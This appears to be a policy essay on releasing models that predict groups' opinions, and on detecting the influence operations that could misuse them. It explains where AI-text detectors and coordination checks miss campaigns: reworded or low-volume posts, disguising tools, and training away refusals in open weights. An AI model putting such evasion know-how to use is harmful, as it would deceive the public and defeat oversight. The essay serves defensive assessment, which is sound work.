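The best commercial classifiers are very accurate on passages of a few hundred words. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 human passages of about 500 words and 594 passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught almost all the passages the models wrote from a short prompt. They missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which a model imitated a particular author, and about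 a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million human passages.

Social media posts are much shorter than 500 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included about 160 human passages of under 50 words in a larger test. In every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of them as AI-written. It usually missed few of the matching AI passages, but it missed 22% of one model's short news items, a sample of only a handful. GPTZero missed more of the AI passages. The open-source classifier in the study wrongly flagged between 29% and 49% of the short human passages.

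Many detectors average a statistic over all the tokens in a passage, so their scores are noisier for short passages. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on long passages so that it wrongly flags 1% of human writing. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. In passages a quarter as long, the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average and wrongly flags about 12% of human writing.

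Janga and Zhan (2026) derived this result in *How Short Is Too Short?* and tested three open detectors on encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews. When they set the threshold of the best detector, Binoculars, to flag about 5% of 200-token human passages, it flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. The other two detectors instead missed more AI writing on short text. When they set a separate threshold for each length to keep wrong flags at 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens but only 22% at 50, roughly the length of a social media post. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

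These detectors use small, old language models, so we can infer little about Pangram from the figures. Tools called "AI detectors" vary widely in quality. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined 135,389 pairs of manuscripts by non-native English writers, each before and after professional editing. Across its 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on its settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT existed and found very few false positives. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones.

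A group-response model has no effect on any of this, because the same chatbot would still write the posts in the same style.

### Coordinated behaviour

Coordination analysis links two accounts if they post the same text, hashtag or web address, or post at the same moments, more often than chance would explain. Analysts then look for tightly linked groups.

Researchers often score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) combined shared reposts, hashtags and links on nine datasets of information operations. The best variant averaged about 0.75. The method easily found the Cuban operation and one of the Venezuelan ones, but some variants did worse than guessing on other datasets.

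Such scores depend on knowing which accounts were really fake, and researchers usually have to rely on the platform to identify them. The evaluation in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) counted only accounts that Twitter had identified, so a method that found a campaign Twitter had missed would score lower for finding it.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by inserting invented campaigns into a record of real activity. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added 5 to 20 artificial channels, which existed only in their data files and pushed fictional claims amid ordinary posts.

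Each older method found only the behaviour it was built to find. A check for identical text ranked copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance once a language model had reworded each post. A check on timing scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, and about 0.5 when they didn't. A newer check compares the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, and it ranked the campaigns perfectly when each channel posted its message four times a day.

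Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. With one vague message a day, the meaning check scored 0.94 on reworded posts and 0.87 when each channel made the claim in its own voice. Despite these high scores, the ten most suspicious channels included only one campaign channel on average in the first case and usually none in the second. To catch 80% of the campaign channels that used their own voices, the check also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32 ordinary channels for every eight campaign channels caught.

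The errors were also politically uneven. The check wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 30% of those offering alternative views of geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Outlets that repeat the same news agencies resemble one another, so they can look like a coordinated campaign. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the related point that not all coordination is manipulation. Members of a trade union may all post the same slogan on the same afternoon because they agree with it.

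A group-response model could weaken the meaning check a little. An operator who used it to give invented people different opinions would produce fewer posts with the same meaning. But each post that disagrees or changes the subject reduces the share of posts that carry the operator's message. A general chatbot can also already supply some disagreement. The timing and link checks would work as before.

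AI personas may also be detectable because they are too similar to each other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model played 100 real channels. The typical simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, against 0.14 among the real ones. A survey-trained model would remove only part of this similarity, because much of it came from the agents reacting to the same news reports in the same model's style. Olejnik suggests checking single accounts too, since an AI persona may stay in character too consistently. Some real people are just as predictable, so this sign would need support from other evidence.

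*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) shows mathematically that combining M types of signal lowers the threshold for detecting a campaign by a factor of the square root of M. With four types, a campaign can be detected at half the strength needed with one.

### Accounts and infrastructure

Some of the most useful evidence comes from infrastructure and timing rather than from what the accounts say. Anthropic connected the roughly 70 news sites of the French agency LKM to a single operator because the sites ran from one shared deployment. Most of the accounts that commented on the articles were created in the same two months, and on one day the sites published nearly identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

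An account's history can also help with detection. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examines how an account's behaviour changes over time, and tests this signal on 32 influence campaigns and a network of AI-driven bots. Posting frequency is much less informative. In the simulations for *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), it separated fake accounts from real ones no better than chance when used alone.

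Published investigations of this kind are case studies, so they rarely give a false-positive rate. Small publishers can share infrastructure for innocent reasons, such as using the same hosting company. Coordinated operators don't always share it. Anthropic linked operators aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK who shared no account infrastructure, relying on other evidence that included a common AI agent platform and set of instructions.

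Predicting what rural pensioners think doesn't help an operator hide a server or change the date an account was opened. Where investigators can get this evidence, releasing a group-response model doesn't make an operation harder to detect.

### Checking a supposed group's opinions

A pollster who suspects that some respondents are fake can compare their answers with those of similar people in a trustworthy earlier survey. Researchers have tested this approach far less than the others, but a group-response model threatens it most directly. The operator's model may even be based on the same surveys the pollster uses for comparison. If the model is accurate for the group, fake respondents who follow its predictions will match the expected percentages on each question.

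Fake respondents' answers may still fail to correlate the way real people's answers do. Suppose a pollster surveys 400 members of a group whose views on taxes and gun laws normally have a correlation of 0.4. If the fake respondents' answers to each question were predicted separately, the correlation among them would be near zero. With 160 fake respondents, the correlation in the whole sample would fall to about 0.24. Chance alone would rarely shift it by more than 0.1, so the pollster would have good reason to investigate. The same check could reveal respondents invented by a chatbot, because their views tend to correlate too strongly.

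It doesn't carry over well to public comments. A comment usually addresses one subject, so there may be no second answer to compare. Commenters also aren't a cross-section of the public.

Defenders could use a released model themselves to estimate what a group would say on a question that no survey has asked. But the model's estimates are typically off by nine points, so defenders could expose only a large mismatch, and even that might have an innocent explanation.

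### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real people:

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, about 9%, are fake. The detector wrongly flags a small share of real accounts, but there are 999 real accounts for every fake one, so false flags outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one.

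A platform that suspended every flagged account would therefore silence almost 10,000 real users to remove 950 fakes. It would do better to review each flagged account before deciding whether to suspend it. At ten minutes an account, this would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it were as accurate as the first, about 900 fake accounts and 100 real people would fail both checks, so 90% of those accounts would be fake. Two text classifiers are unlikely to be independent, because the same plain or formal writing may mislead both. A text classifier and evidence of a shared server have far fewer sources of error in common.

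The problem is far worse with short posts, which give a detector only weak evidence. If the platform used a detector like Binoculars on 50-token posts, it would catch about 220 of the fake accounts and wrongly flag 50,000 real people, so fewer than one in 200 flagged accounts would be fake.

The result also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 comments on a local plan are fake. The detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real comments would flag 3,800 fake comments and 60 real ones, so a flag would be right 98% of the time. If the agency discarded the flagged comments, it would still ignore 60 citizens. Before running the detector, the agency also can't know whether fakes are this common or rare.

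Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. This would add another kind of error, because being AI-written is not the same as being fake. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's release, while the fake comments on net neutrality did not require AI.

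Screening would also flag people who use AI only to tidy up their own writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this with academic abstracts that a language model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. But detectors caught fewer than 4% of fully AI-written versions after a commercial tool had disguised them. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found Pangram much more robust against one such tool, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the tool and the kind of text. An agency that discards flagged comments could still reject honest people's comments at a higher rate than forged ones.

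In some proceedings, the problem may also be smaller than agencies fear. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two proceedings through Pangram, which classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the comments came from companies and organised groups, so we can infer little about mass campaigns from them.

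Wrongly labeling a comment does less damage than wrongly deleting it. H.R. 9643, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), provides for labels on mass comments and for policies on how agencies post and consider computer-generated ones. An agency can also answer the argument in a comment without determining who wrote it. If identity matters, the agency can write to the sender, but few people may reply, as the California air regulator found.

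### What an AI provider can see

A social media company usually first sees an operation when its posts are circulating. An AI company may see it earlier, because operators ask a chatbot to plan the campaign, pick targets, write software and draft the first posts. Anthropic says its systems are trained to detect signs of these tasks. For example, Anthropic stopped the S2T surveillance platform while it was still a pilot.

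The provider can't directly see what an operation does once it goes live, so Anthropic relies on public sources and data from other companies to find out. It also depends on others for leads, such as the group tracking Russia's Wagner network that alerted it to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Bans don't always last, and the producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

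Nobody can calculate a miss rate for this monitoring, because the operations it misses don't appear in any count. Most people who ask how young renters would react to a message are probably marketers, students or campaign staff, so the request becomes suspicious only alongside other evidence, such as instructions to pose as those renters.

A developer that hosts a group-response model would see even less context than a chatbot company does, because a typical query contains only a group, a question and a list of answers.

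All of this depends on the operator using someone else's computers. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately sends no prompts to a company, so investigators must wait for posts and accounts to appear. Olejnik therefore argues that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into finding conversations and the infrastructure behind them.

Operators can already run general models privately, so a group-response model with open weights makes misuse harder to detect only if they would otherwise have sent the same questions to a provider that monitors use. Operators who run the group-response model privately but write with a hosted chatbot would still be partly visible to the chatbot's provider.

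### Forecasting leaves almost nothing to find

Covert opinion forecasting needs no accounts, posts or links, so there is no published text to classify and no network for a platform to map. A ministry that asks a model how a neighbour's public would react to a blockade produces a table of percentages and perhaps a memo. If the government then imposes the blockade, outsiders still don't see the forecast.

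A company might notice the misuse if the model runs on a hosted service, but not otherwise. OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT to assess "public opinion risk", and S2T's operator asked Claude to break sentiment down by nationality. In both cases, the users revealed a good deal about their purpose. A question that asked only how one group would likely react to a border closure would look like ordinary research.

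Once the model runs privately, exposure depends on a leak, a defector, a careless procurement notice or another state's spies. An assessor should therefore not count detection as a safeguard when judging this use of a downloadable model. There is hardly any existing defence here for a group-response model to weaken, but defenders also have no way to limit the damage if its forecasts turn out to be useful.

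### The defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose

Schroeder and colleagues want to make large operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect any defence to be foolproof. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises their approach as looking for statistically unlikely coordination instead of moderating posts one by one. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to rule on whether a political claim is true.

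They would have platforms run such detection continuously, with public audits. They argue that voluntary action may not be enough, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also warn that governments could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms they dislike. The lopsided errors in the Telegram study show that this danger exists even without bad intent. Audits should publish error rates for each community, because average accuracy alone would hide that a detector flags one political community fifteen times as often as another.

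Another proposal would let users switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts that probably come from a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes. At the base rates worked out above, ten of every eleven people named would be innocent, so disclosure makes more sense after a human review than at the moment of flagging.

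They also suggest testing detectors in simulated networks of AI agents. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried almost exactly this, and every detector failed in their simulated Telegram, including one that had detected the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data. The simulated channels were so alike that ordinary ones looked like a campaign. Defenders can still use simulations to generate test campaigns, but they should hide those campaigns in real data until simulated crowds become more varied.

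#### A shared observatory

The "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence and share what they find. It would use narrowly defined, privacy-protecting data, give outside researchers controlled access, and publish verified incident reports. Schroeder and colleagues propose an impartial body to investigate severe cases that cross borders.

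This is the most convincing of their proposals because each defender sees only part of an operation. An AI company may see the plan, a platform may see the accounts, and a hosting firm may see the servers. A good tip also makes each flag more likely to be correct. Suppose a lead narrows the search from a million accounts to 5,000, of which 500 are fake. The same detector would then flag 475 fakes and 45 real people, so 91% of its flags would be correct.

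Sharing can also spread mistakes, because a person wrongly flagged by one platform could lose accounts on several others if they all act on the same list. The observatory should therefore share the evidence behind a suspicion and leave each platform to check it. It would also need steady funding, as well as data from companies that have recently been sharing less with outsiders.

#### Proof of personhood

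A proof of personhood shows that a real human is behind an account. In the version that protects privacy, a person first proves to an issuer that they exist, perhaps with an identity document, and receives a digital credential. A platform can then check that the credential is valid and hasn't been used to open another account there, without learning whose it is. An operator who wants 1,000 fake accounts on that platform would need 1,000 credentials.

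Schroeder and colleagues call this kind of safeguard promising but "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks create their own privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The researchers suggest asking people to verify themselves again periodically, which would limit hijacking but burden everyone else. Paid supporters could also get credentials, since these verify that someone is a person, not that they mean what they post.

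Identity verification does the most harm to people who need to speak anonymously. Rules that require real names may deter bots, but they endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. Verified but anonymous posting reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because users have to trust the issuer not to keep or hand over a record linking the credential to their name. A state that issues the credentials could refuse them to its critics. Even a voluntary scheme could silence people if platforms ranked unverified accounts so low that nobody saw them.

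These drawbacks seem easiest to justify where the result depends on how many people hold a view, as in an online survey or a consultation that reports how many people support a plan. One person with 1,000 identities directly distorts that result, and participants often give their names anyway. The case is much weaker for general political discussion, particularly in countries where the government is the main threat to the speaker. Proof of personhood would not affect covert forecasting in either setting.

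### Measuring what a release would change

An assessor can test directly whether a group-response model makes an operation harder to detect. The safest design follows Antonakaki and Ioannidis, who used fictional claims, posted nothing and kept their prompts and campaign texts private. A chatbot writes two sets of artificial campaigns, and the assessor inserts them into the same recorded data. In one set the chatbot works alone, and in the other the group-response model determines how many accounts express each view. Both sets should have the same number of accounts and posts, the same timing, and equally strong support for the message.

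The assessor then runs the same detectors on both sets, with thresholds that wrongly flag the same share of real accounts, and compares how many artificial accounts each detector catches in each set. The comparison needs many separate campaigns, because accounts in the same campaign tend to be caught or missed together. If the model lowers the catch rate, the assessor should check whether the missed accounts still stand out through their timing, links or infrastructure. A lower catch rate from the meaning check matters most for quiet campaigns on platforms that share no account data with outsiders, because investigators may have little other evidence there.

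## Deciding whether and how to release a model

By this stage an assessor knows what a model would add to each kind of misuse and how much of that misuse anyone would notice. The release decision is rarely yes or no, because a developer can release the parts of a project separately, and some parts reveal far more than others.

### What a developer can release

| Part | What a researcher gets | What a misuser gets | Can the developer withdraw it? |
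|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and its error figures | The idea, and a list of groups the model predicts well | No |
| Code | A way to check and rerun the work | Most of the engineering, but nobody's opinions | No |
| Training data | Material for audits and rival models | The surveyed opinions, and with the code, the model itself | No |
| Weights | Exact replication, a view of the model's internals, private use | Unlimited unobserved queries, and the chance to add groups | No |
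| Query access | Answers to new questions | The same answers, with a record of who asked | Yes |
| Aggregate outputs | A fixed table of predictions | The same table | No, but it holds only what the developer chose |

A developer who publishes the code and training data but keeps the weights back has withheld very little. For example, anyone who has the same public model, the code and the SubPOP data can repeat Suh and colleagues' training on rented hardware.

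Training data may be a file of individual answers or a table showing the share of each group that chose each answer. The file can identify people even without names, since a district may have only one Orthodox teacher aged 52. The table reveals nothing about any one respondent unless the group is tiny.

Someone with a model's weights can extract more information than they could by querying it. Robbani trained a simple statistical model to predict survey answers from the internal signals of one of Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads. The predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the real distributions than Mistral's own answers were. They recovered almost nothing about which groups agreed most on a given question, which is what an operator would most like to know. An assessor who tests only a model's answers may still underestimate what its weights contain.

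Query access is the only option that a developer can switch off later, but users can copy a model by training another one on its answers. Asking 3,000 questions about each of 22 groups takes 66,000 queries and produces a training set about the size of SubPOP. If each account could make 1,000 queries a month, one account would need five and a half years, and ten would need less than seven months. A limit on queries therefore works only if the developer also checks who opens the accounts.

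### How limits on a release fail

A developer can limit a model to coarse groups, such as a whole province rather than the linguistic minority within it. Users may still be able to work out the minority's views by subtraction. Suppose the majority community makes up 80% of a province, and the model predicts that 35% of that community and 40% of the whole province support a measure. Those figures imply 60% support among the minority. But subtraction magnifies errors. If each prediction is typically off by three points, independently of the other, the figure for the minority will typically be off by about 19 points. Limiting the model to coarse groups therefore protects small groups fairly well when its predictions are rough, but poorly when they are exact.

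If the weights are open, the developer has to limit the training data, because users can enter any description into a downloaded model. Even that may not be enough, since Suh and colleagues' models improved about as much on age groups left out of training as on the kinds of group included in it. Withholding a region's data has the same weakness, because a model can apply what it learned from places with the same parties and religions. The developer should test the finished model on the missing region, and if it still outperforms a general chatbot there, the withholding has failed. Leaving a region out also denies its residents any benefits the model would have brought them.

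Structured access lets approved users query a model under conditions, without giving them its parameters. Its weak point is the approval process, because reviewers may not be able to tell whom an applicant is working for. Russia's security service used a commercial polling firm to put its questions to Ukrainians, and an application from such a firm would look like an ordinary request from a pollster. Reviewers may also favour well-known universities over a small institute in the country being studied. Running the service takes money, and a research group with a three-year grant may have to shut it down or hand it to someone else when the grant ends, just as other people come to depend on it.

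Usage terms bind people who have something to lose, such as polling companies and registered campaigns, but a foreign intelligence service will agree to them and then ignore them. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a download page for Apertus 1.5, a pair of fully open Swiss models. The page records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the developers send users updates. However, the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who has the files pass them on, so the page has no record of people who get a copy from someone else.

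In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker or more limited version first and watches what happens before releasing more. This is worthwhile only if the developer can detect misuse between stages and would halt the release in response. It could work for fake comments, which leave traces, but it cannot work for covert opinion forecasting, because several governments could use the model that way for a year without anyone reporting it.

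### Precedents

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a general text generator. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because the company feared that people would use the full model to write deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Outside researchers tested GPT-2 in the meantime. Sarah Kreps, who later ran the experiment on letters to legislators, worked on a study in which readers found the full model's news stories only slightly more credible than those of a version half its size. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

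OpenAI withheld the full-size GPT-2 for nine months, and before it was released, two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published their own copy. The delay gave researchers useful time to study the risk, but it could not have kept the capability out of circulation for long. A developer of a group-response model trained on public surveys is in the same position. Suh and colleagues made SubPOP's code and data public, but another group could have assembled much of it from the same Pew surveys if they hadn't.

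Park, Zou and colleagues planned to restrict access to their simulations of about 1,000 real people. Aggregated responses on fixed tasks would be open access, but researchers who wanted individual responses to new questions would go through a review. The simulations are based on two-hour interviews, which explains the caution. A leak would harm the people who had talked about their lives, and nobody else could reproduce the data by downloading a survey.

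Researchers at Tencent built Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short character descriptions generated from web text. They first published 200,000 and said they would consider releasing more when they could better assess the risks. They later added several hundred million. Their paper had already explained how to generate such descriptions with an ordinary language model, so the partial release mostly affected how much computing time other people needed to get them.

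Centaur, an open-weights model of human behaviour, is a weak precedent for releasing a model that predicts the opinions of particular groups. Marcel Binz and colleagues published it in 2025, having trained it on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts behaviour in tasks such as gambling games and memory tests, so someone running an influence operation learns little from it about what, for example, Catholics in a given province think of their government.

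These cases suggest that the decision to release a model should depend more on where its data came from than on its size or sophistication. Withholding a model was most effective when its data was not available anywhere else.

#### The tests in the Apertus 1.5 report

Apertus 1.5 is a more recent precedent for the process. Before its release in 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the models for an influence operation in a language with relatively little training text. They prompted the models for posts, short articles and social media biographies of journalists and technology workers, using real examples and detailed descriptions of the supposed author. In several such languages, they could not produce texts that evaded common free AI detectors.

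This is only partly reassuring, because most readers never run a detector and free detectors often flag human writing too. Xu and colleagues also give no figures for the test and don't compare Apertus with other open models, although they do make such comparisons elsewhere. In their test on sexual abuse, for example, they found that a modified Apertus complied no better with illegal requests than modified models of the same size that anyone could already download. The influence-operation test needed a similar comparison to assess marginal risk. A group-response model would pass the Apertus test simply because it writes no text, so the result would show nothing about its risk.

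Assessors can learn from how Xu and colleagues organised their tests. Since anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, they also tested versions with the refusals already removed. They gave early access to outside specialists, including a cyber-defence centre of the Swiss defence ministry. The safety lead made a recommendation to the people deciding on the release, and a single risk could block it if it was likely and serious enough. Xu and colleagues keep the detailed criteria private because malicious users might learn from them, but they provide the review on request.

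Removing refusals matters less for a group-response model, which usually has none and returns percentages to anyone who asks. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability. For a group-response model with open weights, limited capability is very nearly the only defence.

### Whether authors' warnings changed what they released

Researchers who build these models now routinely print a warning about misuse. Five papers from earlier sections show how much difference it makes:

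| Paper | What the authors warn of | What they released |
|---|---|---|
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Targeted political advertising, discouraging groups from voting, fake respondents | Code |
| Bang and colleagues | Testing manipulative messages at scale, passing off synthetic answers as real opinion | Code |
| Robbani | Manufacturing opinion that looks representative, reinforcing stereotypes | Code promised on publication |
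| Neruda and colleagues | Political microtargeting and individual manipulation | The full method and an example prompt |
| Lee and colleagues | Microtargeting, opinion manipulation, replacing consultation with simulation | Code, but no raw user records or personas linked to them |

Only Lee and colleagues say they withheld something because of a risk, which was that someone might identify the people in the data. The warnings about manipulation changed the wording of the papers. Holtdirk and colleagues, for instance, say they report their models' performance so prominently, and avoid presenting the results as forecasts, partly because people might trust inaccurate predictions.

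Publishing the code is easier to defend than it looks. Most of the methods run on models and surveys that anyone can get, so keeping the code private would have delayed a competent operator by perhaps a few weeks. Neruda and colleagues argue that "transparency about this capability is preferable to obscurity". They used ordinary OpenAI models, so they had no special model to withhold.

Bang and colleagues' work is a harder case because it corrects a fault that might expose a forger. Chatbots playing invented citizens follow the party line too closely. To correct this, Bang and colleagues give each invented person a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which they depart from their party. They then adjust the answers to match published totals, overall and by party. With one open model, the invented people switched sides on 7.4% of questions when asked twice, compared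 with 15% to 18% for other persona methods. Real respondents switched on 8.1% when interviewed again ten days later. The links between answers to different questions were still less realistic than in a second sample of real people.

An operator who wants believable synthetic respondents can now use public code, an open model and published survey tables. Yao names two commercial services that offer something similar, Synthetic Users and Simile. These alternatives lower the marginal risk of the next release. But they exist partly because researchers published the method despite warning about it, and none of the five warnings includes an estimate of how much risk the release adds. Readers would learn much more from a sentence such as "on the questions we tested, this predicts small groups no better than a general chatbot" than from a list of possible abuses.

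### The argument over openness

Replication is the strongest reason to release weights. A company can change or retire a hosted model, and the same prompt may return different answers even on the same day. Neruda and colleagues repeated some prompts ten times because of this variation, although they had set the models to vary as little as possible. Some research is also impossible with a hosted model. Robbani could not have read the signals of one attention head without the weights, and Bang and colleagues could not apply one of their adjustments to GPT-6.1-Sol because they lacked access to its answer probabilities.

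Survey researchers can use these models for cheap trial runs. For example, a charity that cannot afford a pilot study could use one to spot a question that nearly everyone will answer the same way. Query access provides most of this benefit. However, researchers who hold confidential survey records are often not allowed to send them to an outside server, and Holtdirk and colleagues mention this as a reason to train small models locally.

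Releasing a model also helps defenders, because outside groups need access to a good model to test how convincing or detectable fake constituencies are. A developer could give access only to approved defenders, but it would then be choosing its own critics.

The fourth argument, that the survey data is public anyway, is nearly decisive for national surveys broken down by age, party or religion. It is weaker for questions that no survey has included, and it fails when the developer has paid for new interviews, pooled private datasets or obtained records under conditions.

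People who favour restriction, on the other hand, stress that nobody can recall published weights. This matters less for a broad national model, because general models have improved so fast that a prompted chatbot in 2026 had roughly caught up with the trained models of 2025, so any advantage an operator gains from such a release may last only a year or two. It matters far more when the training data is unique, because a better general model cannot infer what 150 people in one valley told an interviewer last spring unless their answers are published somewhere.

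Models that simulate narrowly defined groups carry more risk, and they can do harm even when they are inaccurate. Robbani found that Mistral-7B represented groups defined by race and religion worst of the six kinds tested, and warns that simulated answers are least trustworthy where misuse would do most harm. Luo and colleagues describe how such errors can persist. Once officials include a simulation in the record of a policy decision, later models may be calibrated against it, so that a rough guess about a minority becomes the accepted baseline.

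Releasing a model's weights gives up the ability to monitor queries. This is a real loss, though often a small one, because a single query reveals so little. A series of queries can reveal more. If one account asks about 60 versions of a blockade, always for the same province, a reviewer has good reason to ask why.

Kapoor and colleagues' procedure does not settle an objection to marginal risk itself, which is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each cut the error for a vulnerable group by one point would together cut it from 19 points to 9, though none would look important on its own. An assessor can guard against this by comparing the model with both the best tools available now and the best available two years ago. If the gap between the model and the older tools is large, the developer should at least not close the rest of it by releasing the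 model.

I think the case for openness is stronger when a model covers broad groups and uses published data, because restricting it would hinder researchers somewhat and operators very little. The case for restriction is stronger when the groups are small and nobody else has the data.

### Turning the three preconditions into release conditions

Luo and colleagues address their three preconditions to both the developers of simulations and the officials who use them. The preconditions concern use in policy, but a developer can turn each one into a condition of release.

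Simulations of marginalised populations should not be treated as neutral technical outputs. Luo and colleagues would give such a simulation no significant role in policy unless its makers have checked it against what the community reports, gathered calibration data with the community's participation, and disclosed the variation that the model misses. If the makers cannot do this, the simulation should leave the group out, and the policy record should prominently say so. Developers who release a model should therefore list the groups for which nobody should use it. Lee and colleagues also suggest that anyone deploying a simulation should report the sample size for each group next to the predictions.

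The second precondition is not to simulate populations without their participation. Luo and colleagues want people to help choose the scenarios and outcomes, since a review of finished work comes too late to change much. This is hard to apply to a group such as all Americans under 30. It is feasible in a small community, but the community's representatives may not share its members' views, and may not want the difference measured. Luo and colleagues count any gap between a model's output and the community's reports as a failure of the model. I would treat such a gap as a reason to investigate, because a good random survey could sometimes be right where the representatives are wrong. In a region where people cannot speak freely, the developer should regard this precondition as unmet.

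The third, accountability, is the easiest to adopt. Luo and colleagues want a named party to be responsible for every important choice, someone the commissioning party does not control to validate the simulation, and affected people to have a formal way to object. They also propose a public report, updated as new uses appear, on who built the simulation, how they validated it, who should interpret it and how people have used it. A developer could publish such a report with any release.

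Luo and colleagues argue that voluntary rules may work well because the community building these simulations is still small. That holds for honest developers and officials, but not for the operators described earlier, who do not belong to that community. These conditions therefore mainly prevent careless harm.

### Rules in force in late 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has no exception for open-source systems. For group-response models, it falls mainly on the operator, because the model's output is a table of percentages, which does not manipulate anyone by itself. A developer who built or advertised a model for deceiving voters would be much more likely to violate the ban.

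The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence an election or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A model that helps campaign staff choose between messages does not clearly fit either category. Since the classification depends on intended use, a developer who intends the model for testing questionnaires should say so plainly and not sell it to campaigns. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so developers need to check the current date.

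A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting political advertisements online, and may not use profiling based on sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising for an election or referendum in the three months before it. These rules restrict the delivery of tuned messages, but they do not stop a campaign from asking a model what Catholics think, and a covert operator who uses fake accounts will ignore them.

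The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, for the most powerful general models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A group-response model made by lightly adjusting an 8-billion-parameter model is far below that threshold.

Leading developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it would address persuasion through rules on model behaviour and use, including limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy set no threshold for persuasion, but its usage policy forbade influence operations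 and the targeting of voters.

The companies wrote all these frameworks for their own frontier models. A university that adjusts an open model has no such framework, although it may inherit usage terms. Meta's policy for Llama 3, for example, forbids passing off the model's output as human, which would cover a fake survey respondent. So a developer can follow every rule above and still release a dangerous model of a small population.

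### Two invented models

This assessment uses Kapoor and colleagues' steps and then weighs the benefits. All the figures are assumptions. The national model covers 22 broad groups. The district model covers 60 small religious and political groups, five in each of 12 districts of a region that a neighbouring state claims. These 60 groups average 3,000 adults each.

| | National model | District model |
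|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Message tuning and fake constituencies | Covert forecasting by the neighbour, or reprisals by either government |
| Training data | Published national surveys | 9,000 private interviews, some about sovereignty |
| Typical error on a yes-or-no question | 8 points | 9 points |
| Typical error of the best general chatbot | 8.5 points | 19 points |
| Other substitutes | Published tables answer most questions | 30% chance that the neighbour can get equally good data itself |
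| Reach | 50,000 people for a typical operator, 5 million for one with an audience | Forecasting needs no audience |
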